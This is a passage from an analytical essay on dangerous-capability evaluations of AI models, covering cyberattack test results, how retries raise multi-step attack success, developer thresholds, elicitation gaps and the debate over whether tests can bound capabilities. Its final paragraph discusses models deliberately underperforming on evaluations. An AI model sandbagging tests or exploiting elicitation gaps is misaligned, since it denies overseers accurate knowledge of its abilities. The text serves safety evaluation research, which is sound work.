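GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed that it was unlikely to get through the network on its own in AISI's setup. If the router had the same fault when AISI tested it, the evidence is somewhat stronger, because the model failed even with that advantage. But the failures didn't show that the network was secure against AI, or that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have helped a skilled person break in.

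The failures also gave little warning of how soon another model would succeed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on CyScenarioBench, a test in which models must carry out a complete attack and recover from failures along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 27 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's was 59 percent. So the older model could already do a good deal that its record on Zero Energy didn't show.

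On a long attack, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a moderate improvement at each step can turn almost certain failure into frequent success.

### When do slips protect people?

Early in 2026, poor execution was a main reason to think AI could not carry out serious cyberattacks alone. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The successes on AISI's two networks have since made that assessment out of date.

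How much protection slips provide depends on what happens after one. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right. Without any retries, it completes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If it notices every failure and can try that step once more, its chance on each step rises to

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99,

and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 90 percent.

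| What happens when a step fails | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 90% | 35% |
| The model notices half of its failures and retries those once | 94.5% | 57% |
| A fifth of failures alert a defender who stops the attack, and the model retries the rest once | 97.2% | 75% |
| The model notices every failure and retries it once | 99% | 90% |

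These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the model always gets one of the ten steps wrong because it doesn't know a rule, retrying won't help. A missing rule can therefore protect people better than an execution error, until someone supplies the rule or the model finds another route.

Retries are easiest when the attacker can check the result privately. Someone looking for flaws in a program can run their own copy thousands of times and check whether it crashes each time. Glazunov and Brand relied on this kind of automatic check.

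Retries are riskier on somebody else's network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm. In its account of The Last Ones, AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so a failed step only uses up tokens. Conditions at a real company with a security team on duty would be closer to the third row of the table, or to the first if the team is very good. An attacker can also give up and try another company. With three similar targets and no retries, the model in the example would succeed against at least one 72 percent of the time.

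Slips probably offer more protection in laboratory work, where materials cost money and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. In two trials that Anthropic ran for its system card, participants spent up to 12 hours drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who could use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards averaged 50 and 57 percent in the two trials, while the others averaged 24 and 27 percent. No participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures. A novice who can't tell which part of the plan is wrong doesn't know what to retry. But this protection depends on who else checks the plan, because a more experienced helper or a later model might spot the mistake.

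### How developers decide that a danger is absent

OpenAI and Anthropic have both based decisions about safeguards on whether their tests could rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI says that a model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In 2026, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. It then tested its safeguards more heavily, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the level. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models.

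Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes how evaluators tried to elicit the model's capabilities. They gave it tools, studied its failures and rewrote their prompts to address them. Where possible, they used a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In the biology tests, they also generated several answers and selected the best.

Anthropic set many of its thresholds in advance. To rule out the ability to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours, it required a success rate of no more than 50 percent on 42 difficult programming problems, and the model scored 23 percent. On a long series of virology tasks, a score below 50 percent would have ruled out the dangerous level, and one above 80 percent would have suggested that the model had reached it. The model scored 69.7 percent, so Anthropic drew neither conclusion from that test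 alone. Leaving such a result undecided is more honest than treating every score below the upper threshold as reassuring.

Some of the other conclusions were less secure. In one programming test, the threshold was a 20 percent success rate, and the model stayed below it, succeeding in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13 percent. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20 percent would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 attempts about a quarter of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was close to the threshold.

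Anthropic also skipped its hardest cybersecurity puzzles because the model had solved only 4 of the 13 medium ones. This assumes that models and people find problems difficult in roughly the same order. Irregular's FrontierCyber results give some reason for caution about that assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium and 17 percent of the hard. The differences may well be noise, but the success rate showed no sign of falling as the official difficulty rose.

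The system card also contains signs of an elicitation gap in Anthropic's own tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four puzzles that required attacking several connected machines, and Anthropic concluded that it had trouble linking steps together. But when researchers gave it a scaffold called Incalmo, which handles the low-level commands, it took all the target data in two of three larger simulations, which had 25 to 50 machines each. The model had five attempts at each simulation.

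The tasks were different, and Anthropic noted that the scaffold didn't yet work outside those simulations, but the comparison suggests that the model was better at planning an attack than at typing the commands. Anthropic also observed that the model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data, which an evaluator following METR's guidelines might call a spurious failure.

### Can anyone prove an upper bound?

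Barnett and Thiergart argue that capability tests can never establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. A model may also have most of the skills that a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails a separate test of each skill might still be able to complete the whole task.

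A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. It shows only that more of the same kind of effort has stopped helping. In the corrected version of Meta's second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt after both 10 and 20 attempts. With tools, it scored 0.51 after 10 attempts and 0.55 after 20.

Redwood Research replies that a developer only needs to know what the people with access to the model could get it to do, not the best performance anyone could ever get from it. The developer hires a team to stand in for the attackers and compares the two groups' labour and skill. If 100 full-time experts can't get the model to complete a dangerous task, a lone terrorist with less skill and less time probably can't either.

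Evaluators may also be able to retrain the model or use a version that doesn't refuse, while the public can do neither through an ordinary chat window. But these advantages disappear if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Redwood Research accepts that no team can substitute for the entire research community, which keeps inventing better scaffolds and training methods. It recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which helps only if the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model.

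Barnett and Thiergart agree with Redwood Research that evaluators could in principle assess misuse by outperforming the attackers. But they think it extremely likely that evaluations at the time of writing missed important threats or drew out too little of the models' capabilities, and they particularly doubt that evaluators can match the resources of a hostile government. Redwood Research's argument is most convincing for a model that stays on secure servers and for attackers who have little money or expertise, and much less convincing for a model that anyone can download.

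A safety margin can cover some of the remaining uncertainty. If a developer thinks a score of 50 percent would be dangerous, it could require a measured score well below that, in case its elicitation was imperfect. The size of the margin should depend on how large elicitation gaps have been. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 23 percent on the difficult programming problems would have to rise about 2.2-fold to reach Anthropic's threshold. METR's RE-Bench score for the earlier Claude model was about 2.4 times Anthropic's. If better elicitation had raised the programming score by the same factor, it would have passed the threshold.

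No reasonable margin would have covered the change from 0.05 to 1.00 on Meta's tests. A stricter threshold can't make up for a test that forbids reasoning, because a score near zero on such a test is almost no evidence of how the model would do with proper tools. Margins are useful only after evaluators have made a serious effort to match what attackers would do.

A model may also underperform on purpose, rather than through a slip or ignorance. Fine-tuning it on the task recovers its ability more dependably than prompting does, but has limits even when the model is doing its best. Redwood Research points out that agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could make them perform worse. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can train a model on known kinds of security flaw, but have no examples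 of undiscovered kinds.
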